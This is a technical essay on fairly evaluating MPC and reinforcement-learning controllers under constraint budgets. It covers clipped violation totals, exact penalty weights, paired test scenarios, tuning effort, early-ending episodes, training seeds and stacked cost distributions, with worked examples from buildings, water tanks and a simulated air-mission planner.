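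Summing signed violations lets rounds under budget cancel rounds over it, and the resulting error grows with the length of the test. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) considers a policy that alternates between ε over budget and ε under it. After T rounds the signed sum is at most ε, which suggests near-perfect compliance, even though the policy has broken the budget in half the rounds. The clipped sum, which counts only the amounts over budget, is εT/2. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) clips violations in the same way, so a largely safe later period cannot make up for large early violations.

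This affects how controllers behave as well as how they score. Pandit and colleagues built a supervisor that picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building each day, with a budget of 10 K·h a day. Two rival methods set their penalty weights from the running signed total, so the weights swung and the policies kept exceeding the budget. Pandit and colleagues' supervisor ignored past slack and had six to nine times less clipped violation than the rivals across the building and a simulated drone. Its measure still averages over the possible days before clipping, so in the main version a policy may exceed the budget on cold days if it stays under on mild ones.

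Shi and Jones designed their controller to use leftover budget later, and some users, such as households, may accept this kind of trade. The evaluator should still report the excess for each episode.

### When a penalty reproduces a hard constraint

A result from optimisation theory called the exact penalty property makes it easier to choose the penalty weight. The shadow price of a constraint is the extra operating cost of tightening it by one unit. If a linear penalty has a weight above the shadow price, the controller chooses the same plan as it would under the hard constraint, provided that some plan satisfies the constraint. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) discusses this property for MPC.

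A small example shows why. Say that the cheapest way to run the house with a violation of v kelvin-hours costs 10 − 1.5v + 0.25v² euros, for v between 0 and 3. Perfect compliance costs €10. The first sliver of violation saves money at a rate of €1.50 per kelvin-hour, which is the shadow price, and further violation saves less and less. With a penalty of w per kelvin-hour, the total cost is

10 + (w − 1.5)v + 0.25v²

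At w = 1 the total is lowest at v = 1, where the operating cost is €8.75 and the penalty €1. This total of €9.75 is less than the cost of compliance, so the controller lets the room get cold. At w = 2 any violation raises the total, so the best choice is v = 0. The plan is the same for every weight above €1.50, including w = 200.

A quadratic penalty wv² has no such threshold. The minimum is then at v = 0.75/(0.25 + w), which is 0.07 K·h at w = 10 and 0.007 K·h at w = 100. It never reaches zero because, whatever the weight, the penalty on a small enough violation is less than the saving from it. Shi and Jones use a quadratic penalty on predicted violations in their MPC, and point out that the same weight can lead to different kelvin-hour totals in different weather and buildings.

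Let C(a) be the operating cost of a plan a, and let gᵢ(a) be the amount by which a exceeds limit i, which is negative if there is slack. Let a* be the cheapest plan that meets every limit, and let λᵢ ≥ 0 be the shadow price of limit i at a*.

1. At the shadow prices, no plan can save more by breaking limits than the breaches cost: C(a) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(a) ≥ C(a*) for every a.
2. Replacing gᵢ(a) with max(0, gᵢ(a)) can only raise the left side, so the inequality still holds.
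3. Now raise each price from λᵢ to a weight wᵢ > λᵢ. This gives C(a) + Σ wᵢ max(0, gᵢ(a)) ≥ C(a*) + Σ (wᵢ − λᵢ) max(0, gᵢ(a)).
4. If a breaks any limit, the last sum is positive, so the total cost of a is higher than that of a*. The best plan therefore breaks none. Plans that break none carry no penalty, so the cheapest of them wins, as under the hard constraint.

This version, which gives each constraint its own weight, follows *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning neural networks that uses the same result. Step 1 is an assumption that can fail. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the theorem for convex problems that satisfy a duality condition. The MPC controllers in the two building studies below make on/off decisions, so their problems aren't convex. For them, the match between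 a heavy penalty and a hard constraint is partly an experimental finding.

### Where the guarantee stops

The threshold is usually unknown. As Jerez and colleagues explain, the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all starting states from which the constraints can hold, and engineers end up tuning the weight instead. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives a formula for the threshold but notes that evaluating it means solving a nonconvex problem over a set that may have no explicit description. If the weight is too large, the solver can no longer detect changes in the original cost next to the penalty, and *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows by example that a very large linear term may do harm.

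The shadow price also rises as the limit tightens. For the drone that Pandit and colleagues simulated, it rose from 0.11 to 6.04 when the allowed average overshoot was cut from 2 cm to 0.5 cm. Too low a weight fails to enforce the limit. In their building example, where the shadow price was 0.31 in their units, capping the weight at 0.1 left discomfort near 29 K·h a day, against a budget of 10. Caps of 5 and 10 both brought discomfort very close to the budget.

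If no plan can meet the constraint, the controller minimises the operating cost plus the weighted violation, so the weight again affects which plan it chooses. As the weight grows, the solution approaches the plan with the least violation.

More importantly for an evaluator, the result covers only predicted violations. Koepele, Wallington and colleagues (2026), in *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts*, simulated an MPC controller that ran a heat pump, battery and heat store under forecast errors. Some heat violations remained even at high penalties, because the controller often planned to have the store completely full or empty, which left no room to absorb forecast errors. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a filter that corrects a learned policy's actions, using an exact linear penalty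 and a safety margin for model error. They set the margin to cover about 95% of errors in their calibration data, but on trained policies the coverage fell as low as 3%. With coverage that low, a predicted violation of zero is weak evidence that the actual violation will be zero.

### Twelve weights on one building

To measure how much the weight matters, Liebeskind and colleagues ran MPC and two standard learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the Brussels house at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. For the strict formulation, they used MPC with a weight of 1,000 and versions of SAC and DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier, which ended at its cap of 100. They also trained both learning algorithms at a fixed weight of 100.

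These weights are easier to interpret when converted to energy. One unit in the study's objective is 0.5 kWh/m² per day, and the house has 192 m², so a weight of 1 makes each kelvin-hour of violation equivalent to using 4 kWh of electricity. A weight of 2 makes it equivalent to 8 kWh, and a weight of 100 to 400 kWh.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (K·h) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat-style controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
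| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.1 ± 5.9 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 ± 0.03 | 14.3 ± 6.6 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 3.8 ± 0.3 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 ± 0.10 | 5.2 ± 0.4 |
| MPC, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC with multiplier | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| DDPG with multiplier | 2.76 ± 0.10 | 12.7 ± 6.0 |

The figures are means over three two-week test episodes, and the ± is the standard deviation over five training seeds. At weight 2, the three algorithms were within 2% of each other in energy use. Moving to the strict formulation raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC.

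The algorithms differed more on comfort. At weight 2, the learned controllers had about twice the MPC's violation. If violations are penalised at 8 kWh per kelvin-hour, the rate in all three controllers' objectives, energy use plus penalty is 9% higher for SAC than for MPC, and 12% higher for DDPG. Part of that gap reflects the MPC's better information. Three episodes are also too few to judge the tails of the violation distribution.

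Removing the last few kelvin-hours of violation takes much more electricity per kelvin-hour than removing the earlier ones. Avoiding one kelvin-hour took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh between weights of 0.05 and 0.4. Between weight 2 and the strict formulation, it took about 13 kWh for MPC, 25 kWh for SAC and 75 kWh for DDPG.

The same weight can also put different controllers at different points on this trade-off. The MPC left the heat pump off until the weight reached somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, while the learners started heating at lower weights. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore compared whole frontiers, meaning the best combinations of energy and violation that each controller reached across the weights. At weights of 0.107 and above, the MPC's frontier matched or beat 12 of SAC's 24 points on both measures, while SAC's frontier matched or beat 7 of the MPC's 24. Most of the MPC's advantage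 came from the two cold episodes. In the mildest episode, SAC's frontier matched or beat 6 of the MPC's 8 points.

### A price that failed on new buildings

Chen and colleagues tested the exact penalty property more directly, with two versions of MPC that differed only in how they treated the comfort band. One had to keep the predicted temperature inside the band. The other could leave the band but incurred a linear penalty, with a weight in watts per kelvin for each zone. They ran both on 30 training scenarios of 30 days each, and on 48 buildings not used to choose the weight. The competition's score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better. The table gives the weighted parts per step, in thousandths.

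| Constraint | Training: comfort | Training: energy and carbon | Unseen: comfort | Unseen: energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Soft, 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Soft, 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

At 100,000 the soft constraint reproduces the hard one, as the theory predicts. At 1,000 the controller has practically given up on comfort.

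The training columns also give an estimate of the shadow price. Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 raises the weighted comfort loss by 1.04 − 0.16 = 0.88, which is an unweighted increase of 0.88/0.6 ≈ 1.47 after dividing by the comfort weight. Energy and carbon fall by 8.32 − 8.10 = 0.22, so each unit of comfort given up reduces them by 0.22/1.47 ≈ 0.15. This is an average over the interval between the two weights, so it only approximates the slope at the band. The competition's comfort weight is 0.6, about four times as high, which is why the hard constraint does so well there.

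Chen and colleagues then re-scored the same runs with lower comfort weights. At a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard constraint was still as good as the best soft one. At 0.06, the soft constraint with weight 3,000 was 1.8% better, and at 0.006, the one with weight 1,000 was 28% better. The ranking reverses at about 0.15, the estimated shadow price. Since only the scoring changed, an evaluator's choice of comfort weight can determine which controller ranks best.

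On the training scenarios, the best soft constraint, with a weight of 10,000, performed 0.2% better than the hard constraint, but on the 48 unseen buildings it performed 3.9% worse on average. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix, while nothing changed in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Only six of the 48 buildings did more than 1% worse, so most of the average loss came from a few places where compliance worsened the objective more. A weight that is safe everywhere has to exceed the highest shadow price, and the penalty then behaves like the hard constraint.

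The exact penalty property describes the best possible policy, which training may not find even when the weight is sufficient. Chen and colleagues trained policies in three ways with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. One used the competition score as its reward, with its fixed comfort weight of 0.6. That weight is well above the shadow price, so the ideal policy for this reward would keep to the band. After three million training steps, however, the learned policy's comfort loss was still 21.2 thousandths per step on held-out scenarios, compared with 1.6 with a Lagrange multiplier and 0.13 with the layer that projects actions into the band. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too diluted because all zones of a building shared one reward.

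On the competition's hidden test buildings, the hard-constrained MPC scored 0.0119, clearly better than the three learned policies, which scored between 0.035 and 0.059. Each score is a single average, so it does not show how a controller performed on the worst buildings.

### From recorded violations to a range of prices

These results suggest an order of work for anyone who has to price violations in a comparison.

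1. Record violations in physical units. Store the depth of each breach at every time step, separately for each constraint, next to the operating cost. Clip before adding anything up.
2. Keep the weight inside the controller apart from the price in the evaluation. The internal weight is a tuning parameter. Try several values for each controller and choose between them on scenarios that do not appear in the final test.
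3. Justify the evaluation price from outside the experiment. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of building control that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial, and such weights reflect what made training work. Better sources are a contract charge, a repair bill or the cost of a substitute service.
4. Re-score the stored runs over a range of prices, and report where the ranking changes.

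The third step, pricing the violation, usually involves some judgement. Koepele and colleagues charged 3 Swiss francs per kWh of missing or excess heat, which they interpret as the cost of an auxiliary heater plus a premium for discomfort. Grid electricity in their study cost at most 0.27 francs per kWh. If the heater were a plain electric one, running it would account for less than a tenth of the charge, and the rest would be a judgement about discomfort. They sensibly repeated the comparison over a range of penalties, and their proposed design performed best at every one. The competition's scoring rule instead expresses discomfort as lost productivity, weighted by the number of people in the room.

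Re-scoring needs no new simulation. The next table shows new scores for four of the Brussels controllers, calculated from their published means. Each score is the whole house's electricity use over a two-week episode plus the penalty, both in kWh.

| Price per K·h | SAC, weight 2 | MPC, weight 2 | MPC, strict | SAC, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | **418** | 421 | 446 | 599 |
| 8 kWh | 510 | **466** | 476 | 626 |
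| 50 kWh | 1,058 | 738 | **659** | 785 |
| 400 kWh | 5,629 | 3,003 | 2,178 | **2,115** |

Each of the four controllers has the lowest total at some price. The leads at 1 and 400 kWh per kelvin-hour are smaller than the variation between training seeds, so they are best read as ties. If electricity costs €0.30 per kWh, the earlier example's price of €2 per kelvin-hour is about 7 kWh, and MPC at weight 2 has the lowest total. It stays ahead of the strict version until the price reaches roughly 13 kWh, or €4. An evaluator who is sure that the right price lies between €1 and €3 doesn't need its exact value to identify the controller with the lowest total.

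Re-scoring compares the controllers as already tuned, so it cannot show how well a method would do if engineers retuned it for each new price. This is a reason to store runs at several internal weights. The price can also change which episodes make up the worst tenth by total cost. They may be the coldest fortnights when the price is low and the episodes with the deepest breaches when it is high. Recomputing CVaR at a new price therefore requires the operating cost and violation of every episode, not just the published means.

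## Running the same test on every controller

An evaluator can settle a comparison using each episode's recorded operating cost and violation only if all the controllers ran the same episodes. The evaluator therefore has to choose the scenarios before anyone trains or tunes a controller.

### Choosing and dividing the scenarios

A scenario is everything in an episode that the controller does not decide, such as the starting temperature, the weather and the times when people are at home. The evaluator first defines the population of scenarios that the test should represent, for instance winter fortnights in Belgian houses with floor heating. The evaluator then divides this population into strata, which are groups of scenarios of similar difficulty, such as mild fortnights, cold spells and starts outside the temperature band. The evaluator must also set the share of each stratum before seeing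 any results, because shares set afterwards could be chosen to favour a particular controller.

Each stratum then needs separate scenarios for training, tuning and testing. Engineers train the policy and fit the MPC's model on the first set, choose settings on the second, and run the finished controllers on the third. Picking days at random from one weather record does not keep the sets independent, because neighbouring days have similar weather. Pinter, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging favors MPC*, split their data by date instead when they compared MPC with a simple rule for running home batteries in 15 German houses. They trained the MPC's forecasts on the first year of data, chose the forecasting network's settings on the second, and tested on the last five months, from mid-July to mid-December. The test therefore missed January and February, which matters when studying the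 tail of the distribution.

In simulation, an evaluator can generate as many test scenarios as computing power allows. For *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues trained policies to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. A mission counts as a violation if it loses a crewed aircraft, brings one back short of fuel or sends one into closed airspace. The team fixed five scenarios before training and tested every policy on 200 variations of each, generated from random seeds not used in training.

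### Identical starts and disturbances

Every controller should run the same test scenarios in the same order. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, ran learned and MPC controllers through 10,000 episodes of each task, one of which was controlling the water levels in four connected tanks. They seeded the random generators for the start, the target, the system's parameters and the noise separately, so that episode 57 was the same for every controller. If one generator ran through the whole test, a controller that ended episode 57 early would use fewer random numbers and then face different conditions from the other controllers in episode 58.

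Pairing the controllers by scenario removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Suppose the weather makes two controllers' costs each vary with a standard deviation of €10, and the costs have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their costs in the same scenario then has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 180) ≈ €4.50. If the controllers ran on separate scenarios, it would be about €14.

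Exact pairing is impossible in the field, since two controllers can't heat one house at the same time. In the Indiana house, each controller ran in a different month and so faced different weather. Mulayim and colleagues call for more comparisons within the same building. Alternating the controllers every few days would expose them to more similar weather, although in a house with slow floor heating, some heat from one controller's turn would carry over into the next.

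The results file needs one row for each combination of scenario and controller. These three rows are invented:

| Scenario | Stratum | Controller | Training seed | Operating cost | Too cold | Too hot | Steps completed | Fallback steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Cold spell | MPC | none | €131 | 0.4 K·h | 0 | 1,344 of 1,344 | 3 |
| 57 | Cold spell | Learned | 1 | €124 | 2.1 K·h | 0 | 1,344 of 1,344 | 0 |
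| 57 | Cold spell | Learned | 2 | €127 | 0.9 K·h | 0 | 1,344 of 1,344 | 0 |

The table has no penalty column because readers can calculate the penalty from the violations and a weight they choose. The violation depth at each step goes in a separate file under the same scenario number.

### Forecasts, measurements and models

A controller with better information usually does better, whatever its method. In the German battery study, MPC with perfect hourly forecasts cost an average of €242 over the five months, compared with €252 for the simple rule. With realistic forecasts, MPC cost €276, so the ranking of the two controllers depended on forecast quality.

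Unequal information also distorts the spread of results. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for testing learned policies, included an MPC "oracle" with a perfect model, the exact current state and knowledge of future disturbances. The only randomness in the tests was measurement noise, which affected the learned policies but not the oracle. The oracle's reward was therefore the same in every run, and it appears in a plot as a single line next to the wide distributions of the learned policies. This is not evidence that MPC has a short tail, because the oracle was never exposed to the noise.

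An oracle is still useful as a ceiling. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, ran an ordinary MPC and an oracle under the same disturbances and averaged the fraction of cost that perfect knowledge saved:

κ = average of (1 − oracle's cost / ordinary MPC's cost)

When they added random disturbances to a cart balancing a pole, neither of the two learning algorithms they tried beat the ordinary MPC, even though κ was 0.88, which suggests a lot of room for a learned policy to improve. The disturbances had no pattern to learn, so no controller without foresight could have closed most of the gap that κ measures. A fair test therefore includes an MPC with the same forecasts and measurements as the learned policy, and labels any oracle as an upper bound on performance. The Brussels comparison did not include such an MPC.

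Training can give the learned policy an advantage by exposing it to the kind of disturbances used in the test. In one of their tests, Lu and colleagues added noise to the water tanks and changed the system's parameters at random. They had trained the learned policies on similar random changes, while the ordinary MPC planned with the unchanged model. The ordinary MPC broke a constraint in 82.6% of episodes, against 1.3% for a neural network policy. An MPC that planned for several possible disturbances at once broke one in 16.4%. Most of the gap closed once the MPC had some information about the disturbances, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to learning.

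### Tuning effort

Both kinds of controller need tuning, and a carefully tuned controller will often beat an untuned one. Bloor and colleagues trained each algorithm with a software library's default settings and a single seed. That is reasonable for demonstrating a benchmark, but it provides little evidence of how well learned policies could perform at their best.

Schulte and colleagues were more even-handed. Their five test problems covered a chemical reactor, a small quadrotor and the cart with its pole under three kinds of disturbance. For each system, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of MPC settings, including the planning horizon and internal weights, so the three cart problems shared one tuned MPC. The team gave two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, 50 trials each per problem, then trained each with five seeds. The MPC search and the final comparison used the same cost function.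 A learned policy beat the tuned MPC on only one problem, a cart with friction and an uneven track that the MPC's model left out. There SAC's average cost was 96.3 against the MPC's 104.2, and SAC won with all five seeds.

Even that result is flawed, because the search tuned the MPC on the simplified model, whereas the learned policies trained on the cart with friction. Tuning the MPC on that cart might have reduced the 8% difference. The study also reports only average costs, so readers can't tell which controller had the worse tail.

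The best internal weights for an MPC can differ from the evaluation's. The evaluation weighted the cart's position error by 20 and the pole's angle error by 200, while the MPC with the lowest cost used tuned weights of 53 and 200.

The tuning target matters as much as the number of trials. On the undisturbed water tanks, Lu and colleagues tried several weights on the state at the end of the MPC's plan. With a weight of 10, the MPC failed in 3.2% of episodes at a cost of 224.8 per step. With a weight of 100, it failed in only 0.4%, but the cost rose to 268.5. An engineer who tunes for low cost would therefore choose a very different controller from one who tunes for few failures. Both sides of the comparison should tune for the same target, which should include the tail of the penalty distribution if the final judgement depends on it.

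Any data used for safety adjustments should count towards the training budget. Bagci and colleagues gave every learner 8,000 simulated missions, and their own method used 2,000 of its 8,000 to calibrate its risk estimates. Outside a simulator, the scarce resource is often the engineers' time. Mulayim and colleagues needed about two days to fit the model for the learned controller and five for the MPC. Researchers cannot equalise such differences, so the report should state them.

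### Time steps, computing time and fallbacks

The evaluator should measure costs and violations at a finer time step than the one on which the controller plans. Many battery studies calculate costs from hourly or half-hourly averages, which lets electricity bought in one minute cancel electricity sold in the next. When Pinter and colleagues recalculated the costs minute by minute, the MPC's average saving over the simple rule fell by 69%, from €30 to €9, for hourly planning with perfect forecasts. In one house, the MPC saved 18% when costs were based on hourly averages but did 4% worse than the rule when they were calculated by the minute. The main cause was battery wear, because the MPC's battery did more work to smooth out short fluctuations.

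That comparison had no learned policy and no violation penalties, but averaging can hide violations in the same way. If a house with a 5 kW limit draws 8 kW for half an hour and nothing for the next half hour, its hourly average is 4 kW, which hides the violation.

The description also has to include the layer that carries out the plan. When Pinter and colleagues applied the hourly MPC plans, holding the exchange with the grid at its planned value cost €242, while holding the battery's power at its planned value cost €309. Comparing a learned policy that acts every minute with an MPC that acts every hour through a poor lower layer would be unfair.

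Computing time is harder to compare because the two methods often run on different hardware. Lu and colleagues disclose that they timed the learned policies in batches on a graphics card and the MPC on a single processor core. An evaluator who cares about deployment should time both on the device that will run them and report the slowest step as well as the typical one. One robust version of MPC in the study took 2.2 seconds for a typical step and about 46 seconds for the slowest.

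A simulation can be paused for 46 seconds while a solver computes an action, but a real plant keeps running. The test should therefore impose the real time limit and specify a fallback for when the solver exceeds it or finds no feasible plan. The controller might apply the next action from its previous plan, hand over to a thermostat or shut down safely. Violations under the fallback should count against the controller that needed it. The same rule applies to a learned policy whose corrective layer finds no acceptable action.

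A very cautious fallback can make a controller look safe because it does nothing, so comparisons need to report a measure of useful output alongside the violation rate. In the air-mission study, every policy could choose to keep the aircraft on the ground. The 14,567 test missions that ended this way had no violations but achieved nothing. Bagci and colleagues therefore report how often each policy kept the aircraft grounded. That figure does not identify every unproductive policy, since two policies flew all 200 missions in one scenario without a violation but hit no targets.

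### Episodes that end early

Many simulators stop an episode at the first serious violation, such as a pole falling over. The remaining steps then add no penalty, so the controller that failed gets a misleadingly low total.

Suppose each test episode lasts 100 steps, and operation costs €1 per step for the first 50 steps and €3 per step after that. A careful policy completes all ten episodes. A reckless policy has the same cost at every step it survives, but it crashes after step 50 in eight of the ten episodes.

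| | Careful policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average cost per episode | €200 | €80 |
| Cost per step survived | €2.00 | €1.33 |
| Average cost where both finished | €200 | €200 |

Dividing the total penalty by the number of steps survived reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the reckless policy's runs still end before most of the high-penalty half of the episode.

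Lu and colleagues used cost per step survived, and reported the failure rate separately. They also gave a version of the cost with a penalty of 100,000 for each failed episode. These are the results on the water tanks with noise and changed parameters, where a full episode has 500 steps:

| Controller | Episodes failed | Cost per step survived | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 82.6% | 216.8 | 713.4 |
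| MPC planning for several disturbances | 16.4% | 236.9 | 273.2 |
| Neural network policy | 1.3% | 238.9 | 241.5 |

The ordinary MPC has the lowest cost in the table, 216.8 per step, if one ignores its failures. The penalty column gives an estimate of how long its episodes lasted. Penalties added 713.4 − 216.8 = 496.6 per step and averaged 0.826 × 100,000 = 82,600 per episode, so the average episode lasted 82,600 / 496.6 ≈ 166 steps. The 17.4% of episodes that ran to the end contributed 0.174 × 500 = 87 of those, which is more than half of the steps behind the 216.8 figure.

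The penalty corrects the ranking here only because the total is divided by the steps survived. Dividing by the 500 scheduled steps instead would give the ordinary MPC (166 × 216.8 + 82,600) / 500 ≈ 237, about level with the neural network. The MPC's failed episodes lasted about 96 steps on average, so they skipped about 404. At the neural network's rate of 239 per step, the skipped steps would have added around 97,000 to an episode's total, nearly as much as the penalty.

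So a penalty for ending early punishes the failure only if it exceeds the cost of the skipped steps. In the invented example, the skipped steps would have cost €150 per crash, and the two policies have the same average total cost if the crash penalty is exactly €150.

The best remedy is to keep the simulation running after a violation whenever that makes physical sense. A house can still be simulated after it gets too cold, and the rest of the fortnight shows how deep the violation becomes and how long recovery takes. Stopping at the first breach would record a violation of perhaps 0.1 K and cut off the tail of the distribution, which the test is meant to measure.

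If the failure does end operation, the evaluator can charge the damage plus the cost of running a backup for the remaining steps. The evaluator should still report the failure rate and the time of each failure separately, since readers may disagree about the charge. Comparing operating costs in the episodes that both controllers completed also helps, as in the last row of the invented example. This comparison is fair for those episodes, but they are probably the easier ones.

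### Scenarios that no controller can satisfy

Episodes that start with the Brussels house too hot violate the constraint under every controller, and they can make up the entire tail of the distribution. Suppose ten of 100 test episodes start this way and each produces at least 12 K·h of violation under any controller. If a controller also accumulates 10 K·h of violation in an ordinary week, the worst tenth still consists of those ten episodes, so CVaR 0.1 doesn't include the ordinary week's violation.

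Infeasible scenarios should be kept in a separate stratum, because the controller will meet hot starts in use and some controllers recover faster than others. To find these scenarios, the evaluator can give an optimiser perfect foresight of each scenario and have it compute the smallest possible violation, V_min. If V_min is above zero, the scenario is infeasible, and V − V_min is the part of the controller's violation, V, that it could have avoided. For nonconvex problems, the optimiser may fail to find a violation-free plan even when one exists.

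Another option is to choose only starts from which success is possible. Lu and colleagues drew the water-tank starts from a region in which some sequence of allowed actions can keep the undisturbed system within its limits indefinitely. Without noise, any failure from such a start is due to the controller. In a simpler task, they drew starts from the whole state space and moved any that lay outside this region onto it. Four versions of MPC with the same planning horizon then each failed in 55.55% of episodes, possibly because the moved starts lay exactly on the region's edge, where a tiny numerical error can cause a failure. Placing the starts slightly inside the region would rule out this explanation.

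An evaluator should not call a scenario infeasible just because the tested controllers did badly in it. In two of the five air-mission scenarios, the constrained learners usually kept the aircraft on the ground, as if no acceptable plan existed. But an unconstrained policy found plans in both that destroyed targets with no violations in 200 test missions. Bagci and colleagues suggest that a few violations early in training were enough to stop the constrained learners from exploring. They distinguish between cases where no acceptable plan exists and cases where nobody has found one yet, and only further search can help in the second.

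### How the mix of scenarios changes the average

An average violation rate depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs in the test. If scenarios of kind z make up a share sᶻ of the episodes and have a violation rate of pᶻ, the overall rate is Σ sᶻpᶻ.

One policy in the air-mission study, trained with the CPO algorithm to keep its average violation rate at or below 5%, had violations in 34 of 1,000 test missions. This rate of 3.4% was within the limit, but all 34 missions were in one scenario, where the rate was 17.0%. Another policy, trained with a Lagrange multiplier, averaged 3.9% overall and 19.5% in the only scenario where it had violations.

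Each of the five scenarios made up a fifth of the test. If the CPO policy's bad scenario made up 5% of missions instead, the policy's average would be 0.85%, and if it made up half, 8.5%. The average would exceed the 5% limit once that scenario's share passed about 29%. The policy is the same in every case, so its average can't be interpreted without knowing the mix of scenarios.

The evaluator should report every stratum separately and weight each one in any overall figure by how often the controller is expected to encounter it. A test can include extra cold spells to learn more about them, provided that the overall figure weights them by their real frequency. Bagci and colleagues compared learned policies and fixed rules but did not include MPC. The same arithmetic applies to MPC because its violations could also cluster in one stratum.

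### Reporting training seeds

Retraining the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. In the air-mission study, the multiplier method was combined with a ban on planned strike routes through closed airspace and trained with three seeds. The resulting policies had violations in 1.1%, 3.9% and 15.3% of their test missions. The pooled rate of 6.8% is not close to any of these.

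It is safest to report every trained policy as a separate controller, each tested on the same scenarios and compared with the MPC episode by episode. Bagci and colleagues did this for each combination of policy and scenario, and declined to calculate statistical bounds from pooled missions because these do not share one violation probability. The report should also include runs that diverged. For example, PPO diverged in Schulte and colleagues' friction test, where SAC beat the MPC.

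An operator will install only one policy, so selecting the best of several is legitimate. The report then has to give the number of policies trained and the rule for choosing among them, and the choice has to use the tuning scenarios. Suppose five policies all have a true violation rate of 5% and the evaluator runs each on 100 test episodes. The best will probably show only two or three violations, so selecting it on that basis and reporting the same result will make it look about twice as safe as it is.

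Pooled results do show what to expect from training a single new policy and installing it without testing it first. An evaluator who wants to know this should say so and train many more than three policies, because running more episodes per policy can't make up for having too few policies.

MPC has no training seed, but its model may come from data and its settings from a random search. If refitting on another month of data changes the controller noticeably, the evaluator should treat the refitted versions like seeds.

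The report should specify how the policy picks its actions, and the test has to use the method that the operator will install. Some learned policies give each action a probability, and the operator can take the most probable action every time or draw one at random according to those probabilities. For policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no ban on closed airspace, Bagci and colleagues found 12 violations in 3,000 missions with the most probable plan and 174 with random draws.

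## Building and reading the stacked distribution

After a fair test, the evaluator has an operating cost and a violation for each controller in each scenario. A stacked distribution plots every episode and splits its total cost into operating cost and penalty, so that a few bad episodes stay visible. No standard procedure has this name, but the construction below combines familiar parts: a cost breakdown, a chart of sorted values and Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

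### The construction

Each trained policy counts as a separate controller.

1. For every episode, compute the operating cost C, the penalty wV and the total J = C + wV. Use the same price w for all controllers.
2. Sort each controller's episodes by J, from the cheapest to the most expensive.
3. Draw each episode as a bar whose lower part is C and whose upper part is wV. If there are too many episodes to see, combine them into groups of 5% and draw each group's mean C and mean wV, but keep separate bars for the worst 5%.
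4. Give all controllers the same axes. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100% of episodes. The vertical axis starts at zero and reaches the highest total of any controller.
5. In a second panel, draw an exceedance curve of the penalty alone for each controller. The curve gives, for every amount x, the share of episodes with a penalty above x. Draw it in steps, without smoothing, and print the share of episodes with no penalty beside it.

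If each bar is as wide as its share of the episodes, the area of the whole stack is the mean total cost and the area of the upper part is the mean penalty. The height of the bar that ends at the 95% mark is VaR 0.05, and the average height to the right of that mark is CVaR 0.05. If the test includes extra cold spells, their bars are narrower to match their real frequency.

The second panel is necessary because sorting by total cost can hide violations. Suppose five cold fortnights cost €300 each without any violation, and three mild ones cost €100 each plus a €150 penalty. The worst 5% by total cost then contain no penalties, and the three violations appear further left among the ordinary episodes, but the exceedance curve still shows them.

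### A worked comparison

In an invented test of 100 paired episodes, the MPC controller has an operating cost of €100 every time and a penalty of €10 in ten episodes. The learned policy has an operating cost of €95 every time and a penalty of €150 in three episodes. Sorted and grouped, the two stacks look like this:

| Episodes, sorted by total cost | MPC: operating + penalty | Learned: operating + penalty |
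|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 90% | €100 + €0 | €95 + €0 |
| Next 5% | €100 + €10 | €95 + €0 |
| Worst 5% | €100 + €10 = €110 | €95 + €90 = €185 |

The learned policy scores better than the MPC on three common measures. Its mean total cost is €99.50, against €101 for the MPC. It violates constraints in 3% of episodes instead of 10%, and the 95th percentile of its penalty is zero instead of €10. But its mean total cost in the worst 5% of episodes (CVaR 0.05) is €185, against €110 for the MPC.

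The €90 in the bottom row is the average of three penalties of €150 and two of zero, so none of the five episodes had a penalty of €90. This is why step 3 keeps the worst episodes separate.

The ranking by percentile depends on which percentile the evaluator chooses. The learned policy's penalty is zero up to the 97th percentile and €150 from the 98th. An evaluator who reported the 98th percentile would have ranked the controllers the other way round.

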